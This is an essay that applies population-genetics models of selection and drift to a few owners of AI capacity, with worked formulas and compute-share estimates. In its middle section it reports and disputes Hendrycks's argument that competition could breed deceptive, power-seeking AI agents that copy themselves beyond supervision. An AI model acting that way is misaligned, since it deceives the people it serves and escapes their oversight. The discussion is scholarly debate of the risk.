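# Selection and chance among a few long-lived owners of AI capacity

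## The question and the ideas borrowed from population genetics

Population genetics studies how the mix of inherited variants in a population changes over time. Selection changes the mix when some variants help their carriers leave more descendants than others do. Drift changes it through accidents unrelated to which variant an individual carries. Which process dominates depends a good deal on population size. In a large population, even small advantages usually make a difference eventually, but in a small one, bad luck can eliminate a variant that was better than its rivals.

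The same two processes can help us think about a future in which a handful of firms, states and magnates own most of the world's AI capacity, meaning the chips, the data centres and the models that run on them. Suppose that every AI system faithfully does what its owner wants. Competition might still favour owners with certain goals and strategies, or the outcome might depend mostly on luck and on who started with what. Few published works address exactly this question. The nearest ones are about whether competition will displace humanity as a whole or produce selfish machines.

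### Five owners with obedient machines

In an invented case, five owners each start with a fifth of all AI capacity, and each earns 10 per cent a year on what it holds. A magnate who wants to settle other planets reinvests all of that income in more capacity. A listed company reinvests 90 per cent and pays the rest to its shareholders. A military government reinvests 80 per cent and spends the rest on its army. A democracy reinvests 70 per cent and spends the rest on pensions. A charitable foundation reinvests only half, because it wants to build hospitals now. All five own AI systems that obey them exactly.

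After fifty years of smooth growth, the magnate holds 42 per cent of the total and the foundation 4 per cent. Every AI system did what its owner asked, and the foundation fell behind because of what it asked its systems to do.

If an earthquake destroys half of the magnate's capacity at some point in those fifty years, the company finishes first instead, with a 34 per cent share to the magnate's 27. The magnate loses more in the earthquake than it gained on the company by growing one percentage point faster for fifty years. At that rate, it would need about 76 years to make up for a halving. Someone who saw only the final shares would wrongly conclude that the company had the faster strategy.

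### Why obedience leaves the question open

Each of the five owners' AI systems tries to do what its principal wants, which researchers call intent alignment. The principal is the person, firm or state whose goals the system serves, in this case its owner. Intent alignment does not describe how the owners fare against each other.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough to keep people in control of their civilisation. They say economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has more reason to keep them educated and fairly content than one that lives on oil revenue. AI that replaces human labour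 would make every state somewhat more like the oil-funded one.

Competition pushes companies and states to replace people with machines. A company that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that lets machines make its decisions, and a state that relies on people for defence or planning falls behind one that doesn't. Those that resist are eventually displaced. Firms that profit from automation can also spend the money on shaping law and opinion in ways that allow more automation. Kulveit and colleagues write that all of this can happen while each AI system follows "the local specification of its goals". They call this process drift, in the everyday sense of a steady movement away from what people want. Geneticists use the word to mean nearly the opposite, a change with no preferred direction.

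*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people could lose influence this way but doubts that those at the top would. If human labour loses its value, income goes to the owners of capital, who by default are human, so the convincing versions of the story end with a few people holding power. Those few can talk to each other, since a small number of countries and companies lead in AI and some dozens of people run them. If alignment works, each of them has a truthful adviser that can warn that the present course ends in disaster. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The notes guess that a world in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

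That figure is one person's guess after a couple of days' thought. The more useful part is the complaint behind it, that nobody has said how strong the selection for "compete viciously" is compared with the owners' own interest in staying in control. The notes then try to build the best case for the other side, which describes selection among owners under another name. In this scenario there are some twenty leading AI companies and several rival geopolitical blocs, and cautious people deploy less AI and found fewer AI companies, so their share of the total shrinks even though nobody attacks them.

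The number of owners therefore matters in two ways. When there are only a few, they can bargain their way out of a race more easily, and chance has more influence on the outcome. The hope of a bargain assumes that each owner's leader is free to slow down, but a chief executive who holds back may lose the job to someone who won't.

### Whether competition breeds power-seekers

The idea that machines might evolve past their makers is almost as old as Darwin's theory. The novelist Samuel Butler published a version of it in 1863. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the modern argument in 2023. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out his argument in order to dispute it.

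Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems seem to meet all three: many models exist, the market keeps the successful ones and drops the rest, and each new model builds on earlier ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so Hendrycks concludes that firms and governments that adopt whatever works best against their rivals will end up with AI agents that deceive, seek power and have few scruples.

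Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the conditions but deny that the conclusion follows. Dog breeding also meets them, yet it has mostly produced meek and obedient animals, because breeders killed the dogs that attacked people or stopped them from reproducing. The result depends on who, if anyone, does the selecting. Blind selection favours whatever gets copied, but a breeder can select for whatever traits they want. As long as people decide which AI systems to build, release and retire, those systems are selected in the way domestic animals are. This doesn't guarantee safety, since an army can select AI systems for lethality, just as some breeders have bred fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

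Rivalry between states does not obviously change this. Boudry (2025) observes in *The Selfish Machine*, a popular account of the same argument, that even hostile governments want powerful AI but not AI that turns on its makers. If so, competition among owners favours obedient machines, which are the starting point for the case of the five owners.

But the reply also moves the problem from the AI systems to their owners. If everything depends on what the breeder wants, it matters which breeders prosper. Lewontin's conditions fit the owners about as well as they fit the machines: owners want different things, they tend to keep wanting them, and some owners grow faster than others. Nobody decides which of the five owners' goals should spread, so selection among owners is closer to blind selection than selection among their AI systems is.

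Customers, courts and regulators also choose among firms, so the process is not wholly blind. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete on safety because passengers demand it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements that followed helped to bankrupt it. In this case, competition punished carelessness. Competition favours whichever traits help a firm survive in its surroundings, and ruthlessness may or may not be one of them. Pan Am, however, operated among paying passengers and working courts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, owners who no longer need workers, taxpayers or ordinary customers will face much less of this kind of pressure.

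### The borrowed terms

The peppered moth illustrates several of the terms. In the early nineteenth century, nearly all of these moths around Manchester were pale and a few were dark. Geneticists call such differences among individuals *variation*. Among owners, variation means differences in goals and strategies, such as the magnate's wish to settle planets and the foundation's wish to build hospitals.

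*Inheritance* is the tendency of a trait to carry over from one generation to the next, as when dark moths had mostly dark offspring. An owner's traits can carry over without offspring if it keeps the same aims and behavior from one year to the next, or if it passes its aims on through an heir, a successor or a charter. Obedient AI probably makes this inheritance more faithful. Human officials build their own power bases and sometimes refuse orders on principle, but Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems under firm control would do neither.

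Factory soot blackened the tree trunks, so birds spotted the pale moths more easily and dark moths left more offspring. Biologists call success in leaving offspring *fitness*. For an owner, fitness here means the long-run growth rate of its resources. For a strategy, it means the long-run growth rate of the combined resources of all owners who follow it. Fitness doesn't measure how good an owner's goals are, and the foundation has the lowest fitness of the five owners but perhaps the best goals. *Selection* is the change in shares caused by differences in fitness. By the end of the century nearly all of Manchester's peppered moths were dark, and in the invented case the magnate's share rises from a fifth of the total to 42 per cent. The speed of selection depends on the *growth gap*, the difference in yearly growth rate between two owners or strategies.

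*Drift* is change through chance events unrelated to the trait. When a storm drowns half the lizards on a small island, the survivors may happen to include more green ones than brown, and the next generation will be greener even though colour did not affect survival. The earthquake that halves the magnate's holdings is also drift if it could as easily have struck any other owner. If the magnate had put every data centre on one fault line to save money, the loss would be partly due to selection, because that strategy made it more likely. Boudry and Friederich mention, as one mark of a fully Darwinian process, that success comes from an individual's own features and not from accident. Five owners fit that criterion poorly. Geneticists express the strength of drift through the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one.

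Selection acts generation by generation, so its speed in years depends on *generation time*, the average interval between the birth of parents and the birth of their offspring. This is about a year for the peppered moth and about twenty-five years for an elephant. Owners who do not die have no generations, but each doubling of total resources can be treated as one generation of selection. In the invented case, the total grows 56-fold in fifty years, which is just under six doublings, compared with about fifty generations for the moth over the same period.

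*Fixation* is the point at which one variant has replaced all the others. Every human carries a broken version of a gene that lets most mammals make vitamin C, so the broken version has reached fixation in our species. Among owners, fixation can mean that one owner holds everything, or that several owners survive but all follow the same strategy. Slow growth alone never reduces an owner's share to zero. The foundation's share would keep shrinking, but it would disappear only through something more abrupt, such as bankruptcy, purchase or conquest.

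A *founder effect* is a lasting result of which few individuals happened to start a population. The Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, descend from a small group of eighteenth-century settlers. They have an unusually high rate of a rare form of dwarfism because one of the founding couples carried the gene for it. Whoever happens to hold the chips when AI becomes able to do most work is a founder in the same sense. If none of the five cares about wild animals, selection among them cannot make that goal prevail, however long it runs.

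### Selection among owners who never die

Selection changes shares. In moths it does so through births and deaths, but it can also act on a state or a company that lasts for ever. Two groves of aspen on a hillside, each a single plant that spreads by its roots, can compete without either one dying; the one that spreads faster comes to cover more of the slope. The foundation is like the slower grove, in that it never has a losing year and its holdings grow more than elevenfold in half a century, but its share falls from 20 per cent to 4.

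Boudry and Friederich cite empires as a case of this kind. Some empires grow at the expense of others, but, as Boudry puts it in the popular version, no parent empire spawns tiny offspring. Boudry and Friederich class such cases as marginal examples of natural selection. The classification matters because selection needs a supply of new variants to build intricate adaptations. Moths produce new variants all the time, so selection can build such adaptations over many generations. Five permanent owners supply only five sets of goals, and once selection has sorted those, it has little left to work on.

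Unlike moths, owners can also change their strategies deliberately. The foundation may notice the trend, ask its AI systems for advice and postpone some of its hospitals in order to reinvest more. The mix of strategies then changes although no owner has displaced another, and the foundation's goals survive because it changed its strategy. Boudry and Friederich make a related point about companies that borrow ideas from competitors: natural selection weakens as improvements pass more freely between lineages.

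How much a shrinking share matters depends on what the owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The foundation suffers only the relative kind. It spends eleven times as much on hospitals each year as it did at the start, and if it cares only about hospitals, it may not mind that the magnate owns ten times as much. If it also wants a say in the laws, or in who gets land, which is in fixed supply, then a fall to 4 per cent is a heavy loss.

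## How selection and chance balance in a small population of owners

In the invented case of the five owners, one earthquake outweighed fifty years of slightly faster growth. Whether accidents usually outweigh strategy depends on the size of the accidents and the number of owners. Population geneticists long ago worked out the mathematics of the same balance between selection and chance, using two simple models of a population of constant size.

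### The Wright-Fisher and Moran models

Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright introduced the older model around 1930. Dawson (2017), in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems*, describes each generation in two stages. The parents produce many offspring and die, and a random cull then returns the population to its original size. Suppose a wood holds five moths, one dark and four pale. If colour makes no difference, each survivor of the cull has a one-in-five chance of being dark. On average one survivor is dark, but about a third of the time none is, and the dark variant is then gone for good.

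If dark moths produce 5 per cent more offspring than pale ones, each survivor's chance of being dark rises from 20 per cent to 20.8 per cent, and the chance that the dark variant vanishes in the first generation falls only from 33 per cent to 31 per cent.

*Population Genetics with Fluctuating Population Sizes* (Chotibut and Nelson, 2016) gives the variance of a variant's share after one generation of pure drift as x(1−x)/N, where x is the starting share and N is the population size. If the share starts at one fifth, it typically moves by chance by 18 percentage points in a generation among five moths and by 1.3 points among a thousand. The 5 per cent advantage raises the share by 0.8 points in both cases. Selection moves the share in the same direction every generation, while the random changes partly cancel. After ten generations among a thousand moths, selection has moved the share by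 about 9 points and chance by about 4.

The Moran model, from 1958, replaces one individual at a time. At each step one moth reproduces, and each moth's chance of being the parent is proportional to its reproductive rate. One of the five, picked without regard to colour, then dies, and the newborn takes its place. If dark moths reproduce at 1.05 times the rate of pale ones, the first step adds a dark moth with probability 16.6 per cent, removes the only dark moth with probability 15.8 per cent, and otherwise leaves their number unchanged. The ratio of the first two probabilities is 1.05, and Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2026) note in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* that it stays the same however many dark moths there are.

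This constant ratio leads to an exact formula for the fixation probability, the chance that a variant ends up with the whole population. Write r for the relative reproductive rate and i for the number of individuals that carry the variant at the start. Because steps up are r times as likely as steps down, each additional carrier raises the fixation probability by 1/r times as much as the carrier before it did. The increases form a geometric series, and they must add up to 1 when all N individuals carry the variant. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, sums the series and gets

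fixation probability = (1 − r^−i) / (1 − r^−N)

or simply i/N if the variant has no advantage. So a variant that makes no difference, and that starts with a fifth of the population, takes over a fifth of the time, in a population of any size.

When N is 5, a 5 per cent advantage raises a variant's probability of taking over only from 20 per cent to 22 per cent. With the same starting share, the probability is 63 per cent when N is 100 and more than 99.9 per cent when N is 1,000. Small populations also help inferior variants. A variant that reproduces 5 per cent more slowly than its rivals still takes over a population of five 18 per cent of the time, but practically never takes over a population of a thousand.

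One colour also takes over sooner in a small population. By Chakraborty's formula for variants without any advantage, this takes about ten replacements on average in a population of five moths with one dark, and about half a million in a population of 1,000 with 200 dark.

### When selection outweighs drift

Motoo Kimura found a formula in 1962 that covers both models and many others. In a haploid population, one whose members carry a single copy of each gene, a variant with starting share p and advantage s has the fixation probability

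u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where N is the effective population size. The effective size can differ a good deal from a head count. In a 1956 experiment on more than a hundred populations of sixteen fruit flies each, the populations drifted as fast as idealised ones of 11.5 flies would.

Effective size differs even between the two models. Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, treat them as the two ends of a single model in which some fraction of the population is replaced at each step. They find that the Moran model has twice as much drift per generation, because the number of offspring varies twice as much between individuals. Five moths in the Moran model therefore have an effective size of 2.5. With that size, Kimura's formula puts the chance that the descendants of one moth with a 5 per cent advantage take over at 22 per cent.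 This matches the exact result, even though the formula relies on an approximation meant for large populations.

The formula depends mainly on the product of N and s. Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, explains this product as the strength of selection, s, divided by the strength of drift, 1/N. By a rule of thumb from *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts*, selection decides a variant's fate when Ns is far above 10, and the variant behaves as if it were neutral when Ns is far below 1. Between those values, both selection and drift matter.

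A good variant that starts out rare can die out by chance even in a large population. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane found that a single mutant with advantage s takes over with a probability of about 2s divided by the variance in offspring number. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a broad class of large populations. In the Wright-Fisher model the variance is about 1, so a single mutant with a 5 per cent advantage dies out roughly nine times in ten, even in a population of billions.

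### Evidence from living populations

Kimura proposed in 1968 that most evolutionary change in molecules comes from drift acting on mutations that don't affect fitness. Tomoko Ohta extended the idea to mutations that have a small effect, usually a harmful one. In this nearly neutral theory, many mutations have an s close to 1/N, so whether they spread depends on population size. Selection removes the harmful ones from a large population, but they can spread by luck in a small one, so Ohta predicted that small populations would accumulate more of them.

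*Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* tested this on bacteria that live inside the cells of other organisms. These bacteria pass from one host to the next in small numbers, so their effective populations are small. As the theory predicts, drastic changes to their proteins were more common throughout the genome.

Michael Lynch applied the same reasoning to the mutation rate. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should favour more accurate copying of DNA. But the rarer mistakes become, the less a further improvement helps, until the benefit is too small to overcome drift. Lynch called this limit the drift barrier. Drift is weaker in larger populations, so they should be able to evolve lower mutation rates.

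Comparisons between distant species fit this well. Single-celled organisms such as yeasts and algae have huge effective populations, and according to the review *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, their mutation rates are two to three orders of magnitude lower than those of vertebrates. In *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016) studied mutations that add or remove pieces of DNA in 14 species of bacteria and more complex organisms. Their results also imply that larger populations have lower rates.

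The explanation is less certain than the pattern. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* estimated the barrier for a range of organisms and found that the mutation rate was above it in every one, by a factor of more than 3,000 in baker's yeast. If drift alone kept mutation rates from falling, they should be near the barrier. The review also raises doubts about whether the theory explains the differences among mammals, whose effective populations vary much less. The biological record strongly supports the general claim that selection fails to act on small advantages in small populations, but its support for any precise figure for what counts as small is weaker.

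### Five owners with fluctuating fortunes

The balance between selection and chance among five owners depends on how much their capacity fluctuates, as well as on their number. An owner of data centres might lose a tenth of its capacity in a bad year, whereas a moth either leaves descendants or doesn't. Putting N = 5 into the formulas without accounting for this difference could therefore overstate the role of chance.

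Suppose that N owners of equal size follow one of two strategies. Each owner's growth in a given year is the average for its strategy plus a random shock with standard deviation σ, and the shocks of different owners are independent. If the first strategy has share x, then xN owners follow it. Their shocks partly cancel, so the average of them has variance σ²/(xN). The average shock among the other owners has variance σ²/((1−x)N). The share of the first strategy moves by about x(1−x) times the difference between these two averages, and working out the variance of that gives

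yearly variance of x = x(1−x)σ²/N

In the Wright-Fisher model, the variance of the change in x over one generation is x(1−x)/N. A population of N owners therefore drifts as much in a year as a Wright-Fisher population of N/σ² individuals does in a generation, so its effective population size is N/σ².

Biologists have long had the same result for animals. Shpak's *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number* describes a 1974 model by John Gillespie in which σ² is the variance in offspring number and the drift term has exactly this form. The effective size can be larger than the number of owners because the Wright-Fisher model is very noisy. Individuals in that model leave one offspring on average, with a standard deviation of about one, and more than a third leave none. Five owners whose holdings fluctuate by 30 per cent a year have much less variation, which gives them an effective size of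 56.

The following table illustrates Kimura's formula with this effective size, using invented values. The better strategy grows 2 percentage points a year faster than its rival and starts with a fifth of all capacity.

| Yearly volatility (σ) | Effective size of five owners | Better strategy prevails, starting with one owner of five | Better strategy prevails, starting with four owners of twenty |
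|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 125 | 64% | 98% |
| 30% | 56 | 40% | 83% |
| 100% | 5 | 22% | 27% |

If no strategy had an advantage, the figure would be 20 per cent throughout. The better strategy does far better among five owners with steady holdings than among twenty with very volatile ones, so having few owners does not by itself make chance dominate. Halving the volatility has the same effect as quadrupling the number of owners.

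The number of owners who start with the strategy also matters. At 30 per cent volatility, a better strategy that starts with a single owner has a 40 per cent chance of prevailing among five owners and a 36 per cent chance among a thousand. The owner among a thousand starts with a much smaller share, but is about as likely to have an early run of bad luck. If 200 of the thousand owners start with the strategy, it is almost certain to prevail.

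A drift barrier also limits selection among these owners. Growth gaps well below σ²/N have little influence on who wins, and for five owners with 30 per cent volatility σ²/N is 1.8 percentage points a year. The magnate grows one point faster than the company, which is below this threshold, and five points faster than the foundation, which is well above it. Competition among such owners would eliminate extremely generous ones fairly reliably but would hardly favour reinvesting everything over reinvesting 90 per cent.

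The effective population size depends heavily on whether the model includes the random cull used in Wright-Fisher models. *Selection Against Demographic Stochasticity in Age-Structured Populations* (2007) considers animals that vary in their number of offspring and also go through such a cull, which makes the effective size N/(1+σ²) instead of N/σ². For five owners with 30 per cent volatility, including the cull lowers the effective size from 56 to 4.6 and the better strategy's chance of success from 40 per cent to 21. Data centre owners do not normally face a yearly cull that randomly wipes out some of them and doubles others, so N/σ² seems the better choice for ordinary business. N/(1+σ²) would be more suitable for a period of frequent wars or expropriations.

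Gillespie's model also implies that, if the strategies differ in volatility, noise effectively lowers a strategy's average growth by σ²/N, a reduction that is largest in small populations. Shpak compares animals that produce a single clutch of ten with animals that spread nine offspring over nine clutches, where each clutch survives or fails as a whole. The first type leaves slightly more surviving offspring on average, but the second type does better in any population smaller than about 82. Shpak questions part of Gillespie's derivation, but computer simulations broadly support the result. With five owners, a strategy with 30 per cent volatility would lose 1.8 points a year against a perfectly steady one, nearly all of a 2-point lead. Volatility also lowers an owner's compound growth, an effect known as volatility drag.

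### Where the illustration fails

The five owners in the invented case each have their own strategy, which changes the mathematics. In Kimura's formula a variant can die out by bad luck, because its last carrier may leave no offspring, but an owner that lives for ever and never goes bankrupt always has something left to grow from. The faster owner gains 2 per cent a year on a given rival, plus or minus shocks that may be far larger. As with the moths, the steady gains add up faster than the shocks do, so given unlimited time the faster owner ends up with nearly everything, however large the shocks are.

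Selection may take a long time, though. If the compound growth rates of two owners of equal size differ by 2 points and both have 30 per cent volatility, the faster one has a 63 per cent chance of being ahead after fifty years. That chance takes about 1,200 years to reach 95 per cent. Among permanent owners, then, luck mostly delays the outcome, and can decide it only if something such as a conquest or a limit to growth ends the contest early.

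Equal holdings don't last either. After ten years of 30 per cent shocks, an owner with moderately good luck (one standard deviation above the middle) holds about two and a half times as much as the typical owner. Drift is stronger when holdings are unequal, because the fortunes of the largest owners no longer average out. An effective number of owners, based on the Herfindahl index (the sum of squared shares), should then replace N.

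Shared shocks can help or hinder selection. A worldwide recession that halves everyone's holdings leaves their shares unchanged. If half of the variance in the example comes from shocks that hit all owners alike, the better strategy's chance rises from 40 to 60 per cent. But a shock may instead hit everyone who follows the same strategy, as a blockade of Taiwan would hit all owners who buy their chips there. Adding more owners with that strategy does not average out such a shock.

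The formula allows only for small, independent changes, so it leaves out mergers, which can end a strategy suddenly. If the magnate buys the company, the company's goals may vanish while it is still growing at a healthy rate. The formula also takes the growth gap as fixed, so it leaves out advantages that increase with size, which would let early luck turn into a lasting lead.

In both basic models, whoever expands displaces others regardless of type. Pecho and colleagues consider variants that always displace a member of another type, which they call replacers. In a population of five, their method gives a single replacer with no reproductive advantage a 31 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 20 per cent for an ordinary variant. A 5 per cent reproductive advantage would raise the ordinary variant's chance by only two percentage points. Once four of the five are replacers, the remaining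 individual has a 3 per cent chance of retaking the population. Owners with similar goals who did not attack each other would resemble replacers, and they might prevail without growing any faster than their rivals.

The standard models keep the total population fixed, but total AI capacity will certainly change. The calculation still holds if the total grows without changing shares, but Chotibut and Nelson show that fluctuations in the total can favour one competitor. They consider two species that do equally well at the normal population size, one of which grows faster when there is room to spare. Random fluctuations in the total then give the *slower* species an edge. The effect is proportional to 1/N, so it would be strongest among a few competitors. Whether anything similar happens among owners depends on how they respond to booms and shortages.

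### When harsh selection favours the lucky

So far, a larger growth gap has always improved the better strategy's chances. Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026) show in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* that harsher competition, beyond a certain point, reduces those chances, even though it penalizes every weakness.

In their model, each individual has an underlying quality, which its offspring inherit with small random changes. An individual's performance is its quality plus luck, which is not inherited. In every generation the best performers reproduce and the rest die. As the researchers let fewer individuals reproduce, improvement speeds up at first. Past a critical point it slows down, and the individuals with the highest quality never reproduce.

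This happens because top quality and extraordinary luck are both rare. If the bar is so high that nobody clears it without extraordinary luck, most of the few individuals of the highest quality will have ordinary luck and fail. The winners come from the much larger group just below them, which is big enough to include some very lucky members. Talyigás and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable when there is too much pressure to score well on it, whether that pressure comes from people or, as here, from selection.

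How strict selection can be before it stops helping depends on how much luck varies compared with the inherited changes. If luck varies three times as much, the critical point in their formula is the square root of the population, or about 316 survivors out of 100,000. If luck varies less than the inherited changes, there is no such point, and stricter selection keeps helping. When luck dominates, the effective population size is also tiny. With luck varying three times as much, two randomly chosen individuals have a common ancestor only about three generations back, even in a population of millions. Chance could therefore still dominate in a world with thousands of owners if only a few survived each round of competition.

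The model doesn't apply directly to five owners, because it describes a large population with a constant supply of new variants, and its exact critical point holds only in the limit of very large numbers. But the same underlying problem can arise with five equal owners that have 30 per cent volatility, if one grows 2 points a year faster than the rest. If a war or a wave of takeovers left only the owner with the best results in a single year, the faster owner would survive about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance alone. If the elimination came after fifty years of growth, it would survive about 33 per cent of the time.

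## Counting the owners who effectively compete

The formulas for five owners assumed that all five held equal amounts. Real holdings are unequal, so simply counting the owners can be misleading. If one owner has 96 per cent of all AI capacity and four others have 1 per cent each, almost everything depends on what happens to the largest owner.

Economists measure this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

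H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ is the first owner's share of the total, s₂ the second owner's, and so on. The effective number of owners is 1/H. Five equal owners have an H of 0.2 and an effective number of 5. In the lopsided case H is 0.92 and the effective number is 1.1. The index is also the chance that two chips picked at random belong to the same owner.

### Why the squares measure luck

Suppose, as before, that each owner's yearly growth is an average rate plus an independent shock with standard deviation σ. The growth of the total is then the average of the owners' growth rates, weighted by their shares. A weight of s multiplies a variance by s², so

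variance of the total's growth = σ²H

A group of unequal owners therefore fluctuates as much as 1/H equal owners would.

The economist Xavier Gabaix applied this to whole economies in 2011. If a country had a million equal firms, each with a volatility of 12 per cent a year, independent shocks to them would move total output by only about 0.01 per cent a year. But real economies contain a few very large firms, which keep H well above zero however many small ones there are. Gabaix attributed about a third of the variation in American output growth to events at the hundred largest firms. He called this the granular hypothesis, because the largest firms are like grains too big for their shocks to average out.

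### The labs that use the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates who uses and who owns the world's AI chips. It measures them in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives medians and 90 per cent intervals for five labs at the end of 2025. The last two columns are calculated from the medians.

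| Lab | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share among the five | Squared share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 10.0% | 0.010 |

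The squares add up to 0.22, which gives 4.5 effective users. The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because Epoch is unsure how much of their parent companies' capacity these labs get. But the effective number varies less than the individual estimates, since any combination of values inside the five intervals puts it between 3.6 and 4.9.

According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's spending on compute has since grown faster than OpenAI's. If Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI while the other labs' spending stayed the same, the effective number would still be 4.5.

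The number changes far more with the choice of which users are counted. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Recommender systems, smaller labs and many other customers use the rest. The article estimates that the chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s, depending on how long installation takes. If every user outside the five were tiny, there would be between 17 and 31 effective users worldwide. This larger count suits a contest over shares of all compute, while the frontier count of 4.5 suits one that only frontier labs can win. Epoch AI has so far covered only American labs, so even the frontier count omits Chinese labs that compete on the quality of their models.

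The worldwide count could fall quickly. In one scenario from the same article, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total, and use about 80 per cent of it within five years. If they split that evenly, there would be at most about three effective users.

### The companies that own the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so a list of compute owners looks quite different from a list of AI developers. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch's figures for each company: about 5 million H100-equivalents for Google, just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for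 Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.

The squared shares of these five in the world total of about 20 million add up to 0.124. That gives an effective number of about 8 if the remaining 29 per cent is widely spread, or 4.8 if a single owner holds all of it. The true number is probably much closer to 8. The remainder includes the chips of all Chinese companies, which together own just over 5 per cent of the total according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

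Google's share affects the effective number of owners most because it is the largest and the shares are squared. Most of Google's capacity is its own chips, called TPUs, which Epoch AI puts at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. The effective number of owners is 8.8 at the low end of that interval and 7.7 at the high end. The other companies' holdings are uncertain too, but Epoch points out that some of the errors are shared. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch thinks, the estimates for all of Nvidia's big customers are too low, which affects their shares less than their totals.

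Errors in the remainder also affect the effective number. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April 2026 correction that removed about a million H100-equivalents wrongly counted among the other owners. Without that correction, the effective number would have been almost 9.

### Whose goals the chips serve

About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to companies such as Anthropic. During the lease, those chips train and run Anthropic's models, so Anthropic is the principal whose goals the AI systems serve. When the lease ends, Google can rent the chips to another company or use them itself. Counting labs therefore shows whose goals the systems serve this year, while counting chip owners shows who would keep the capacity if a dispute ended the lease.

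A rental deal can change the effective number of labs without changing the effective number of owners. In 2026 xAI, the Elon Musk company that now belongs to SpaceX, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Applied to the end-2025 figures, that deal would lower the effective number of labs from 4.5 to 4.2, although no chips would change owners.

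For a contest over growth, OpenAI is a better unit to count than its customers, because it keeps the revenue and can buy more chips with it. The customers' goals still shape what the chips do. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served its customers, around a billion people, and a system that obeys its user for ten minutes has that user as its principal during that time.

The people who control a company may not be the people who profit from it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes a structure that separates the two almost completely. A company formed by the seven co-founders gets 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters but has no claim on profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. Strategic partners mainly hold shares that earn money but carry no votes. Counting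 by profit, by votes or by board seats therefore gives a different principal each time.

One person can also control several companies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* groups Tesla's chips with those of small owners and lists xAI separately, but Musk runs both. If Musk is the principal, the two companies' chips should be counted as one owner's.

Counting by state gives an even smaller number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Even if the rest is scattered among many countries, the effective number of states is only 1.9. That number is right only if governments can direct the chips on their soil. A government that merely taxes and regulates data centres has some influence over them but isn't their principal.

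### Owners whose fortunes move together

All of these counts assume that each owner has its own luck. If the shocks of any two owners have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

variance of the total's growth = σ²[H + ρ(1 − H)]

With ρ at 0.5, the five labs together fluctuate as much as 1.6 independent labs would. This smaller number describes the risk that total AI capacity rises or falls sharply, not how much chance changes each lab's share of it.

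Owners' shares of compute change when a shock hits some owners and spares others, as a shock to a shared supplier can. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI rely mainly on Nvidia's chips, DeepMind uses Google's TPUs, and Anthropic uses a mixture. If the only shocks were ones that hit all of Nvidia's main customers equally, the shares of OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI would rise and fall together. The three would then count as one owner with 55 per cent of the five labs' compute, and the effective number of owners would fall from 4.5 to 2.5. A shock to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips for both Nvidia and Google, would come closer to hitting all five labs equally.

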